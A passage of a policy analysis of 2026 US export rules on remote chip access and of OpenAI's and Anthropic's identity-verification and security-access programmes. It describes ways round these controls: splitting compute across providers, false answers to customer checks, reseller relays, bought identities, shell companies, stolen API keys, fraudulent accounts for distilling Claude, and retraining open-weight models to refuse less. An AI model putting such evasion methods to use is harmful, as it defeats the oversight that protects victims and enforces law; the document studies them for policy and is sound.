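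BIS responded with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). As an interim final rule, it took effect when it was published on 19 November 2026, while BIS was still collecting comments. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if the supplier knows that it provides, or will provide, a significant amount of compute to companies from restricted countries. The restricted countries are Macau and those under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

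Suppose Harbour, a fictional data-centre company in Japan, orders 4,000 Nvidia H100 chips from a US supplier and plans to rent 900 of them to a Singapore company whose parent is headquartered in Shenzhen. The supplier needs a licence if it knows about the plan and those 900 chips exceed the limit. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that, under the export regulations, being aware that something is highly probable counts as knowing it.

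The tenant's Singapore address makes no difference, because the rule applies to any company whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, is in a restricted country. BIS had used the same test for chip sales since November 2023, but some companies were unsure whether it still applied after the Diffusion Rule collapsed. BIS issued guidance on 31 May 2026 confirming that it did. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes the guidance as closing an ambiguity. In the guidance, BIS (2026) also told legitimate data-centre operators that, "until further notice", they did not have to stop using the chips they already had.

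The rule is less clear about individual owners. BIS's licence requirement refers to a parent company, but Jones Day reads the rule as also covering companies that individuals in restricted countries own or control. BIS expects data centres to investigate "direct or indirect ownership or control" by such people. A careful operator would therefore ask whether a customer has a shareholder in Shanghai, even if it doubted that the licence requirement covered individual owners.

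Harbour also has to consider who its customers serve. The limit applies to compute that it provides "to or for" a restricted company, even through an intermediary. Renting chips to a British start-up with British owners could fall under the limit if the start-up used them to train a model for a company in Beijing. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the rule can apply when a permitted customer trains models for a restricted company or just provides models to it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing rental contracts may not give operators the right to ask customers about this.

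### Twelve million points of processing performance

BIS measures computing power in "total processing performance", or TPP. The rating is a chip's maximum speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its rating is

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800.

The rule's limit is 12 million points, added up over all the chips that restricted companies can use:

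12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

This is close to the roughly 750 that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) takes from the news site TechCrunch. Harbour's 900 chips come to 14.2 million points, so its supplier needs a licence. If the Singapore company had wanted only 700, the total would have been 11.1 million, and the supplier would not have needed a licence under this part of the rule. The other 3,100 chips do not count if no restricted company can use them. WilmerHale's account suggests that the count covers all restricted customers together. If so, two unrelated Chinese tenants with 400 chips each would exceed the limit.

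Harbour cannot avoid the limit just by dividing the chips between two buildings, because BIS adds up compute across "linked data centres". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The link may be purely digital. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider whether to separate the compute that serves restricted customers from the rest.

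To see how much a customer can do at the limit, suppose that it uses 760 H100s for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds. Chips in a large training run spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that they achieve 40 per cent of their maximum speed. The customer then gets

760 × (9.9 × 10¹⁴) × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

That is less than an eighth of the estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Matching GPT-4's training at the same rate would take a little over two years. Training with 8-bit operations could roughly halve that time, because the chip performs them about twice as fast.

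Egan and Heim would have limited the total number of operations, whereas BIS limits how much computing power a customer can use at once. A Chinese company can therefore stay just below the BIS limit and train for years. But 760 chips are far fewer than a developer would want for a competitive new model, so the limit also affects customers who adapt existing models or run them for users. WilmerHale calls the limit notably low and notes that the Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice that amount without a licence, as a low-volume order.

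### When a data centre will not answer

The supplier is expected to keep records of Harbour's customer checks, including whether restricted parties own or control any of those customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). If Harbour cannot or will not provide enough information, the supplier must treat this as a warning sign. If the supplier does not resolve the doubt, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, and the supplier then needs a licence to ship. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) therefore treats these checks as essential for suppliers.

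This is stricter than the equivalent rule for banks in one respect. A bank may accept a customer's list of owners unless it knows of facts that cast doubt on it, while a chip supplier that gets no answer about a data centre's customers has to assume the worst. This presumption gives Harbour a strong reason to answer, but not necessarily to tell the truth. If Harbour gives a plausible false answer, the supplier has no refusal to resolve and may have no reason to be suspicious.

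Even when no licence is needed at first, the supplier must tell Harbour that a later change of use may require one. Suppose Harbour starts with only Japanese customers and signs the Singapore company a year later. The chips don't move, but BIS treats the change as a new transfer, and Harbour must get the licence itself. This duty applies to whoever holds the chips, including an operator that had no part in importing them. WilmerHale finds no exception for data centres run by US companies.

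BIS decides on each licence individually. It exempts compute used solely for commercial recommender systems, such as software that ranks an online shop's products, if the company reports the arrangement. Systems that generate new content do not qualify for the exemption.

A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there too high. Recipients with US headquarters or a US ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier reports monthly on the shipments. BIS also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with measures such as import restrictions and tighter chip controls. A data centre operator that complies with the rule could therefore lose business because others in its country evaded it.

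Data centres that already provided more than the permitted compute to restricted companies have 90 days from 19 November 2026, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". This threat is much less effective against an operator that already has all the US chips it needs. WilmerHale adds that the rule does not identify which existing prohibition these licences would lift.

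BIS also says that some of the earlier arrangements were already illegal because the 2023 controls required a licence when a restricted company was the only remote user of a data centre's compute or used more than half of it. It wants companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* mocks the claim, because the 2023 rule did not expressly mention rented compute and BIS later said it would not enforce restrictions that would have limited such rentals. An operator now has to weigh the benefits of reporting itself against the chance that it never broke the law.

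### Megaspeed and the problem of intermediaries

Chinese companies have used intermediaries before. *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the Chinese company iFlyTek rented access to Nvidia A100 chips through third parties. It also mentions an accusation that SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, used intermediaries to buy banned components.

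More recent allegations concern Megaspeed, a cloud company that buys Nvidia's chips. The Vanguard USA, again citing TechCrunch, says that the US government has reportedly wanted to place Megaspeed on a special entity list. This claim is third-hand and unproved, and it does not establish that Megaspeed rented chips to a restricted company or that a customer check failed. But Megaspeed is in the position where checks are hardest, between a chip supplier and users whom the supplier never meets.

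A fictional case shows what checks under the November rule could and could not detect in this position. Suppose that Harbour rents 3,000 chips to Palmyard, a Singapore company with local directors, local shareholders and no parent abroad. Palmyard secretly uses them to train a model for a company in Shenzhen. Harbour checks the company register and the directors' passports and finds them genuine. It then asks who Palmyard's customers are. If Palmyard refuses to say, Harbour cannot give its supplier a full answer and may not receive its next shipment of chips. If Palmyard falsely names three Singapore banks, Harbour may believe it, because the banks' contracts are confidential and Harbour cannot tell from an ordinary training run who ordered it.

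The money is probably a better clue than the identity documents. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, Palmyard's annual bill would be

3,000 × 8,760 × $2 ≈ $53 million.

A new company with three modest contracts could not pay that, so Harbour should ask for accounts and evidence of where the money comes from. Under Egan and Heim's proposal, a provider could report Palmyard to the government if its funding was unclear, and Palmyard might then have to explain the source or lose access. Egan and Heim would also look for large data flows to and from a country of concern, which might show Palmyard sending its finished model to Shenzhen. Neither sign is conclusive, because investors can legitimately fund a start-up for years and Palmyard could hide the transfer by sending the model through a server elsewhere.

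Harbour also earns $53 million a year from Palmyard, which gives it a reason not to look too closely. The November rule offsets this incentive because Harbour could lose access to future chips, but only if BIS finds out. BIS could put Palmyard on the Entity List after an investigation, but Palmyard's owners could form another company. The government spot checks that Egan and Heim suggest seem most useful here, because few companies rent thousands of chips and an official inspector does not depend on Palmyard's business.

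### Does BIS have the authority?

In 2009 BIS advised that its export regulations did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS reasoned that the provider exports nothing because the customer receives no chip, software or technology.

BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would extend its powers to foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. The House of Representatives passed it on 12 January 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* names two Republican and two Democratic senators behind the Senate version. The bill had not become law when BIS issued the November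 rule, and it will lapse if this Congress does not pass it before the next one convenes in January 2027. WilmerHale infers that BIS thought it needed a new law, and doubts that existing law authorises every part of the rule.

BIS replies that the rule is a "logical extension of existing controls". This argument is stronger when a supplier ships chips to Harbour knowing that a Chinese company will use them, because the chips are physically exported and BIS has long restricted exports according to their expected use. It is weaker when Harbour already owns the chips and merely accepts a new tenant. BIS can point out that its regulations treat a change in an item's end use or end user within a country as a transfer. A court would still have to decide whether renting time on a chip makes the tenant its user in that sense, given that BIS had said for years that renting out computing capacity was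 not an export.

The November rule also apparently does not prevent a Chinese company from renting chips in Virginia, because a chip that stays in the United States has not been exported. The Institute for Security and Technology says that the Remote Access Security Act aims to bring some foreign use of computing power hosted in the United States under export control. Northmoor's 2,000 chips would be well over the limit, but Northmoor is a Delaware company and could rent them from an American data centre.

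### Privacy, splitting and foreign providers

Customer checks could also become a way to monitor everyone who uses the cloud. Egan and Heim try to prevent this by limiting full checks to the largest customers and relying on billing records. This approach works fairly well for a threshold based on total operations, which a provider can calculate without seeing any data. It works less well for the November rule, because a provider cannot tell from billing records whether a British start-up is training a model for itself or for a company in Beijing, or whether a system only recommends products. Harbour would have to ask for contracts or technical details, which the customer might reasonably consider secret. The high limit on chips at least spares ordinary customers who rent only a few.

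A restricted company can stay under the limit by renting 700 chips from each of three unrelated providers, for a total of 2,100. Running at 40 per cent of their maximum speed, these chips could match the estimated compute for GPT-4 in about nine months. Training a single model across three companies' data centres is difficult because the chips need very fast connections. Splitting the chips among providers is much easier for a company that wants to run many small experiments or serve a finished model to users. If the customer did connect the three sites, they might count as linked data centres, but each provider would have to know about the others, which again requires the kind of information sharing that Egan and Heim proposed.

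The remaining worry is that customers will leave for providers outside US control. Egan and Heim opposed a complete ban on Chinese cloud access partly because it could cost American companies business and encourage China to build its own alternatives, whereas customers who rent from a US provider remain visible and can lose access at any time. The American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* argues that the Remote Access Security Act and a related bill would probably hamper AI development in the United States as well as abroad.

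The November rule applies to US-controlled chips wherever they are, which reduces the advantage of moving to a foreign cloud company. A customer that leaves a US provider for Harbour faces the same limit. The customer can avoid it by using chips that US export law doesn't cover, if it can find enough of them and they are good enough. It can also try to obtain chips inside China under the January 2026 policy, in which case US officials would depend on a Chinese company's own customer checks to learn who was using them.

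## Identity checks by OpenAI and Anthropic

Customers who use a model through its developer's own service don't need to rent chips, so compute providers' identity checks don't cover them. OpenAI and Anthropic run their own identity checks on some of these customers. The companies set their own rules for these checks and have changed those rules several times since 2025.

### Age, identity and access

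Press reports often fail to distinguish between checks that have different purposes. Some checks establish a user's age. Anthropic allows only adults to use Claude and disables an account if it detects signs that the user is under 18. Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude* explains that the user can recover the account through Yoti, an outside company. Yoti can estimate the user's age from a selfie, examine an identity document or accept proof of age from its own app. It then deletes the images and tells Anthropic only whether the user passed. The result does not include the user's name, so it would not help Anthropic trace anyone.

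Since April 2026, Anthropic has asked some users for a physical government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, users may get this request when they try to use certain capabilities, during routine "platform integrity checks", or for other safety and legal reasons. The contractor Persona collects and holds the images, and Anthropic can view them when necessary, for example to review an appeal.

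Users who fail the check can try again and then ask Anthropic for help. Banned users must file an appeal instead. An earlier version of Anthropic's page lists being under 18 among the reasons for a ban after verification, so a 17-year-old could lose his account by proving his identity with a genuine passport.

Anthropic also revised its privacy policy to cover these checks. PPC Land's *Anthropic's new privacy policy adds biometric checks to Claude accounts* reports that the company published the new version on 8 June 2026, effective 8 July, and that the changes apply only to consumer accounts. Biometric Update's *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback* reports that, under the policy, Anthropic may ask for proof of age or identity "in certain circumstances". By August Anthropic was also checking organisations, which had to give their legal name, address and registration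 number.

OpenAI began checking identities earlier, starting with organisations that wanted its most advanced models through its API, the interface developers use to build on them. Under the original rules, which Singh reported in Business Standard in April 2025, someone from the organisation had to show a government ID from a supported country, and one ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days. Forrester's *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models* predicted that the rules would keep out developers from hostile countries and tie each developer to a single client.

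Under the 90-day limit, one person could have verified about four organisations a year. By October 2026, OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* allowed each person to verify only one account or organisation and warned that further attempts might lead to blocked access. The newer limit mainly hinders anyone who needs thousands of accounts, as the operations that copied Claude did, but it also inconveniences legitimate users such as consultants with several clients.

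OpenAI may now ask for a company's tax or registration number, official documents and evidence that the applicant can act for the company. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's public instructions mention the beneficial owner, whom a bank would have to identify. Northmoor, the fictional firm that plans to break into hospital networks, could probably pass either provider's check with its genuine registration and its director's passport.

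### Daybreak

OpenAI's ordinary safeguards block many requests about attacking computer systems, including some from people who defend such systems. Vetted users get fewer refusals through its trusted-access programme, Daybreak (formerly Trusted Access for Cyber). The Stack's *OpenAI rolls out new access levels for members of its AI security club* reports that the company introduced two tiers, Blue and Red, in August 2026.

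Blue is for defensive work such as analysing malware, responding to break-ins and confirming that a fix has worked. Red also allows authorised attacks on systems and research into new vulnerabilities, and it gives access to models that OpenAI trained specifically for security. Red users need a further approval to use GPT-6 Cyber. In late November 2026, Blue users got fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol, but only Red users got fewer refusals from the newer GPT-6.2 Astra.

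Individuals can apply only for Blue. They must be adults and verify their identity, and OpenAI considers what they want to do, the risks, and whether they can "strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". A bank's customer check has no equivalent to that last criterion. According to *Request Daybreak Access*, OpenAI also asks for additional identification and details of professional use, but does not expect these measures to prevent all misuse.

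Since 1 October 2026, OpenAI has also required individual members to have a paid plan and a hardware security key, a small device that stores a login secret that cannot be copied off it. A login saved on a phone or in a password manager does not count. When a member registers a new key, the key sends signed information about its model so OpenAI can confirm that it qualifies.

The key protects the account after the identity check. Without it, a criminal who tricked a verified tester into revealing a password might get the tester's access without showing any ID. The key also makes selling an account less convenient, though a determined seller could mail the key to the buyer. It doesn't stop a verified member with bad intentions.

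In an organisation, any employee can start an application, but an administrator must approve and submit it. OpenAI may ask about the organisation, its security expertise and the work it wants to do. If OpenAI approves the application, an administrator must still give access to particular staff or projects. Employees who use OpenAI's coding app must then switch on the access there.

OpenAI says it may verify enterprise customers through the organisation instead of checking individuals. An employee could therefore get access without showing OpenAI a passport, because their employer has chosen them. Governments similarly rely on universities to sponsor foreign students.

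### Is the employer a guarantor?

OpenAI's terms from August 2026 make an employer more than an attester that only confirms its staff's good character. As the customer, the employer warrants that its application is accurate, accepts responsibility for everything done with its approved accounts, and promises to report suspected misuse. If someone uses those accounts in breach of the terms and OpenAI has to pay a third party, the customer must reimburse OpenAI, including reasonable legal fees. The usual limits on the customer's liability do not apply. The only exception is for government bodies that cannot legally agree to such a clause.

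Suppose an employee of a security consultancy uses the firm's access to break into a hospital's computers. The hospital sues OpenAI and wins $3 million, and OpenAI spends another $500,000 on lawyers. The consultancy would owe OpenAI $3.5 million. If the hospital never sued OpenAI, the consultancy would owe nothing under this clause, even if the hospital lost just as much. The clause therefore protects OpenAI and helps the victim only indirectly, although the hospital could try to sue the consultancy.

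The employer is close to being a guarantor for its staff, because it selects people whom OpenAI may never have examined and agrees to pay for what they do. But nobody guarantees the employer, so when the company itself intends harm, the clause is only its promise to pay for its own wrongdoing. The terms require no deposit or insurance, so if Northmoor had only $50,000, OpenAI could recover at most that amount of the $3.5 million.

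Unlimited liability gives a large, honest company good reason to limit access to employees who need it and to monitor how they use it. The risk of losing access may matter more, since OpenAI can suspend a customer at its sole discretion, without a refund or a lawsuit. OpenAI has since put the Daybreak name on the application form and may have changed the terms too.

The person who submits the form confirms that they have authority to sign for the company and then has to show a government ID, which gives investigators a name to start from. But only the company agrees to pay OpenAI, so a director could let a company with no assets fail without necessarily losing their own money.

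### Anthropic's programme for security professionals

Anthropic publishes more detail about the evidence it wants. In early December 2026, its *Cyber Verification Program* had three tiers. Defense Access was open to individuals and organisations, and Anthropic aimed to decide on applications within two days. Red Team Access was for organisations that test systems by attacking them, with up to 75 approved users. Specialized Access was for authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, with up to 25 users.

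Applicants for Defense Access verify their identity or business and describe their security work. Organisations must also attest to certain security controls. Red Team Access requires proof of a track record. An established testing firm can prove this with a recognised accreditation, membership of an international association of security teams, or recent credit for finding a flaw listed in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. A smaller firm without any of these must have been registered for at least a year, have public information about its services and employ at least two testers with certificates in offensive security. It must also supply a redacted contract or test report, or a client reference, from the past 12 months.

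These requirements would hinder Northmoor much more than a passport check. The firm is two months old, so it would have to wait another ten months and find two certified testers. But a recent CVE credit would exempt it from both requirements, and a skilled intruder may well be able to earn one by finding and reporting a flaw. Anthropic says that meeting the listed conditions doesn't guarantee approval, so its reviewers can still reject an applicant they find suspicious.

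Northmoor would also need separate approval to test hospitals as a service to clients. Anthropic would ask how the service works and which company officer is responsible for signing off on it. If Northmoor claimed to test only its own systems, it could skip this approval, and Anthropic would have to notice from Northmoor's requests that the target was a hospital. Anthropic normally requires members to let it retain their data so it can monitor for misuse, but it exempts some organisations.

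Anthropic prefers evidence it can check with the issuer, such as an entry in a certification directory, and says that a screenshot or LinkedIn profile is usually not enough. Other parts of an application depend on trust. An organisation applying for Red Team Access attests that it runs background checks on its staff. A client who gives a reference vouches for the firm, but Anthropic's instructions do not say that the client loses anything if the reference is false. The penalty Anthropic describes is narrowing or withdrawing access.

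Some customers apply through another company's software. *Cyber Safeguards*, from the coding-tool maker Cursor, says the company helps its customers apply but takes on none of Anthropic's obligations under the programme. Cursor also isn't a party to the agreement between the customer and Anthropic, so that agreement gives it no stake in the customer's good conduct.

A genuine security firm can still be refused access because of circumstances it cannot easily change, such as its country's laws. In October 2026 Anthropic said it considered whether a local government could force an organisation to hand over its access, and was more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. It reviews every application for Specialized Access with the US government.

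### The block on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government restricted foreign access to two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, soon after their release. Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* suggests that Anthropic may have wanted identity checks to make the models available again. This is plausible, because a company allowed to serve only Americans needs a way to identify them, and an internet address gives at best a rough location, which doesn't establish nationality.

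The dates make this explanation less likely. Anthropic published its new privacy policy on 8 June and its system card for the two models, a report on their abilities and risks, on 9 June. The policy therefore came before the block, so the explanation would hold only if Anthropic had warning of the block. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* also quotes Shihipar, an Anthropic engineer, as saying that identity verification was "unrelated to the Fable or Mythos rollout".

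The block applied to foreign users, but neither report describes an order to verify nationality. Anthropic's ordinary identity check would have been a poor way to verify it, because the company accepts driving licences, which US states issue to many foreign residents and which generally do not prove citizenship. A reliable check would have required a passport or another document that shows nationality.

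Anthropic later widened access. On 21 August 2026 it announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* that Mythos 5 was available in its security product. In October it added a newer version, Mythos 5.1, to all three tiers of its programme, including the one open to individuals. The published rules did not require applicants to be American. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to make more organisations eligible, in the United States and abroad.

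### Faces, anonymity and missing documents

It is risky for Persona to hold selfies alongside passports because people can't replace their faces after a theft as easily as their passwords. The Next Web reports a security incident in which someone found about 2,500 accessible files of Persona data on a US government-authorised system. It adds that nobody has fully described how sensitive the files were, so the incident does not establish that any Claude user's passport leaked.

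Anthropic replies that Persona encrypts the data, that contracts limit how its partners may use it, and that Anthropic does not train models on it. Contracts give Persona a reason to be careful, but they cannot recover a stolen image. The law may provide a stronger incentive. The Next Web notes that Illinois imposes penalties of $1,000 to $5,000 per violation on companies that collect facial geometry without proper consent. A company that did this to 100,000 people, at one violation each, could face at least $100 million in penalties. A company with valid consent would avoid these penalties, even if a leak later harmed its users.

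Deleting the images after the check, as Yoti does, would reduce the risk. If Anthropic wanted to trace a user who did harm, someone would still have to keep the user's name, but it is less clear that anyone needs to keep the selfie, except perhaps briefly while the user can appeal.

Identity checks also make it harder to use a model anonymously. A journalist investigating a criminal gang, or an employee wondering whether to report an employer, may not want a company to be able to connect their passport to their questions. The usual reply is that most people never have to take a check. This is a good defence of programmes such as Daybreak, where people apply for something extra and can keep using ordinary models if they decline the check. It is a weaker defence of integrity checks on existing users, because Anthropic does not say exactly what triggers them, so users cannot know in advance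 how to avoid one.

Both companies require original, physical government ID and reject photocopies and digital driving licences, which is a problem for people who lack these documents. OpenAI accepts residence permits and US-style employment authorisation cards, which helps some migrants, but its list of supported countries excludes others. Neither company's instructions mention the applicant references that the US identity guidelines allow for people without the right documents.

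A valid document does not guarantee access either. In *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI*, a post on the company's forum, a user says they passed Persona's check and were then refused access without an explanation or a chance to appeal. This is one person's account, but it is consistent with OpenAI's rules, which prevent support staff from overriding a decision or revealing the details behind it. OpenAI also removed some individuals from Daybreak Blue after correcting a technical fault in its verification process. It apologised and told them to apply again, with no guarantee of success.

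Keeping the reasons for a refusal secret has some value, since a detailed explanation could show a fraudster what to change. But a human reviewer could still correct an obvious error without revealing how the system works. Anthropic comes closer to this. It invites users who run out of attempts to contact it, and it lets applicants to its security programme reapply after seven days with better evidence.

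### Models that need no account

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it. Northmoor could download such a model and use it without an identity check, and could also retrain it to refuse less often. If Northmoor rented a few chips for the retraining, the compute provider would see only a small, ordinary bill.

This is a serious objection to checks on capabilities that open-weight models already have. Such checks inconvenience honest users, while a competent criminal can use an open-weight model instead. The objection is weaker for the strongest restricted models, as long as open-weight models remain behind them. In that case the checks delay criminals' access to a capability, and the value of the checks depends on how long the delay lasts and how defenders use that time.

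Suppose a hospital group has 1,000 serious software flaws and can fix 150 a month with the help of a restricted model. It can fix 900 before criminals have an equivalent tool if open-weight models take six months to catch up, but only 450 if they take three. The relevant delay is the time these models take to catch up in hacking ability, which may differ from the time they take on general tests of knowledge or reasoning.

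The hospital group also needs access quickly. If it spends two of the six months waiting for approval, it can fix only 600 flaws before open-weight models catch up. A slow or mistaken refusal therefore uses up time that the check was supposed to give the group for fixing flaws.

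## Identity fraud and the fake accounts used to copy Claude

How long open-weight models lag behind restricted ones depends partly on whether open-weight developers can copy the restricted models. One way to copy a model is distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". The student can gain much of the teacher's ability with far less time and computing power than the teacher's developer used.

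Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but a competitor's terms may forbid them from copying its model this way. Copying a competitor's model also takes many accounts if the competitor limits each customer's usage and bans customers it suspects.

### What Anthropic says happened

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of running the campaign described earlier, which used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000, less than 1 per cent of the total, to DeepSeek. Each account averaged about 690 exchanges, which an honest programmer could easily reach.

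Individual requests could also look innocent. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its reasoning. The prompt became suspicious when variations on it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

Anthropic says it identified who was behind the accounts using IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same actors. The DeepSeek accounts shared payment methods and synchronized their requests. Metadata from Moonshot's accounts matched the public profiles of its senior staff. MiniMax's campaign matched its published product plans, and when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

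Shared payment methods suggest that one operator controls a group of accounts, but they do not identify the operator. A match with a product schedule could be a coincidence, but a match with particular employees is much more specific. Anthropic describes this evidence without publishing it, so outsiders have to take the attribution largely on trust.

Anthropic's accusations grew in September, when *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) named seven Chinese developers and attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, about nine times the total Anthropic had reported in February. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. DeepSeek, a minor participant in February, made over 12 million exchanges in two weeks of July. Anthropic may have become better at detecting the campaigns, but its February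 bans and public accusations evidently did not stop them.

### Replies and outside evidence

DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not replied to the February accusations when Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts* and TechInformed reported them. Others have defended the technique, known as distillation, on grounds unrelated to whether the accounts were fake. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) presents it as a widely accepted method that US laboratories have recast as theft and a security threat. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive published a letter in July, co-signed by Meta and Microsoft among others, urging policymakers not to confuse legitimate ways of developing models with unauthorised data collection.

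Critics also accuse Anthropic of hypocrisy. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, notes that the company paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who said it had downloaded their books from pirate libraries. The charge of hypocrisy affects how much sympathy Anthropic deserves, but not whether its account is accurate. The company's political interests are a better reason for caution. VentureBeat points out that Anthropic has campaigned for limits on chip sales to China and used the February findings to support them.

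The best outside support is the NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), an advisory about the copying of American models. The agencies name six companies, including the three from February, and say that these have copied Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The advisory isn't entirely independent, since Caixin Global reports that OpenAI and Anthropic championed the investigation. The agencies are also imprecise about dates, listing GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, although OpenAI did not release it until August 2025. Still, the advisory covers several US developers' models, which makes it hard to dismiss large-scale copying as Anthropic's invention.

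It is less clear how much the copying helped. Anthropic's head of threat intelligence told Fox News that the gains were "substantial" but that the company could not measure them precisely. Just Security cites the Brookings Institution's view that distillation may partly explain how Chinese developers come close to US performance with much less computing power.

A Chinese compliance specialist told Caixin Global that US companies had lobbied instead of suing because neither country's law clearly defines distillation. VentureBeat considers a contract claim more promising than a copyright claim, but hard to enforce against a foreign company that hides behind resellers and false names.

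### Who uses an account after the check

Anthropic introduced passport checks only in April, so the February campaigns do not show that such checks fail. Before then, according to *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026), opening an account required a phone number, a foreign payment card and a matching billing address. The campaigns of May to July took place after the checks began, but Anthropic was checking only some users and does not say how many of the fraudulent accounts had passed.

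Even a perfect identity check establishes only who applied. The applicant can then sell, lend or rent out the account, and the provider's records will still show a genuine name.

Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, describes a large market that depends on this. Merchants open or acquire accounts in bulk and supply them to "transfer stations", which are servers outside China that forward customers' requests to Claude as their own. The customers include students, hobbyists and companies, and some pay as little as a tenth of the official price. Most people in the chain do one job and never meet the others, so the market can replace a banned account within hours. *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic's Geolocation Restrictions* describes the trade similarly and reports that sellers openly offer Claude accounts on the shopping site Taobao.

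Qian relied partly on informal conversations, and *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* cautions that nobody has independently verified some of her claims. But Anthropic found a clear example of the same arrangement. An account used to write a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, was a reseller's relay with more than a dozen unrelated customers. Together they had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One of them, a virologist, had spent about an hour on the grant application. Even if the reseller had shown a genuine passport, Anthropic would have learned the reseller's name but nothing about the virologist.

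The end user may not know that Claude is involved. Anthropic says that Moonshot secretly forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days and presented the answers as the work of its own Kimi model. One of these customers, who Anthropic believes is linked to the Chinese military, was analysing surveillance footage of a particular person.

Resellers also deceive their customers about which model they are selling. Qian cites an audit of 17 such services by researchers at Germany's CISPA institute. A model sold as Gemini 2.5 scored 37 per cent on a medical test, compared with 84 per cent for the real one, so the buyers were probably getting a cheaper model.

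### Stolen, invented, borrowed and bought identities

A stolen identity belongs to a real person who does not know someone else is using it. The thief may have the victim's documents or steal access to an account the victim already has. In one case in Anthropic's September report, criminals stole a company's API key, the code that lets its software use Claude, and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. They never had to go through an identity check because the company was already a customer.

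An invented identity belongs to no real person, though it may combine real details with false ones. The fraudster may also forge a document or generate a face to match. Qian says AI tools can now produce documents and faces convincing enough to pass some remote checks, but she doesn't say how often they succeed.

People can knowingly lend an identity, for example by taking the check as a favour to a friend or by sharing a work account. Employers can also be deceived into giving access to an impostor. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a fraudulent employment scheme from North Korea. In such schemes, a worker gets a remote job under a false or borrowed name, and the employer then opens genuine company accounts for him. Since an employer can choose which of its staff get Daybreak access, it could give restricted capabilities to someone it has never correctly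 identified.

Other people sell their identities. According to Qian, agents recruit people in poorer countries to complete checks in person. She compares this to the black market around Worldcoin, a project that scans people's irises to prove that each user is a different human being. Merchants there collected scans in Cambodia and Kenya and sold them for under $30. At $30 each, 24,000 identities would cost

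24,000 × $30 = $720,000.

Verified Claude accounts may cost more than iris scans, but a large AI developer could afford several times that price. The people who sell images of their faces may lose more than the developer does, because a buyer can use the same images to open fraudulent bank accounts in their names.

A shell company can serve the same purpose as a bought identity. Anthropic says that MiniMax used one with no visible connection to itself to set up a reseller. The reseller offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own, so Anthropic infers that MiniMax wanted to collect the customers' conversations as training data. Since September 2025, Anthropic has barred companies that are more than half owned from China, but it can apply this rule only when it knows who owns a company. The shell-company experiments showed that genuine incorporation papers often don't reveal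 the owner.

Borrowed and bought identities are the hardest for an identity check to catch because the document is genuine, the face matches it, and the person on camera is willing to take the check.

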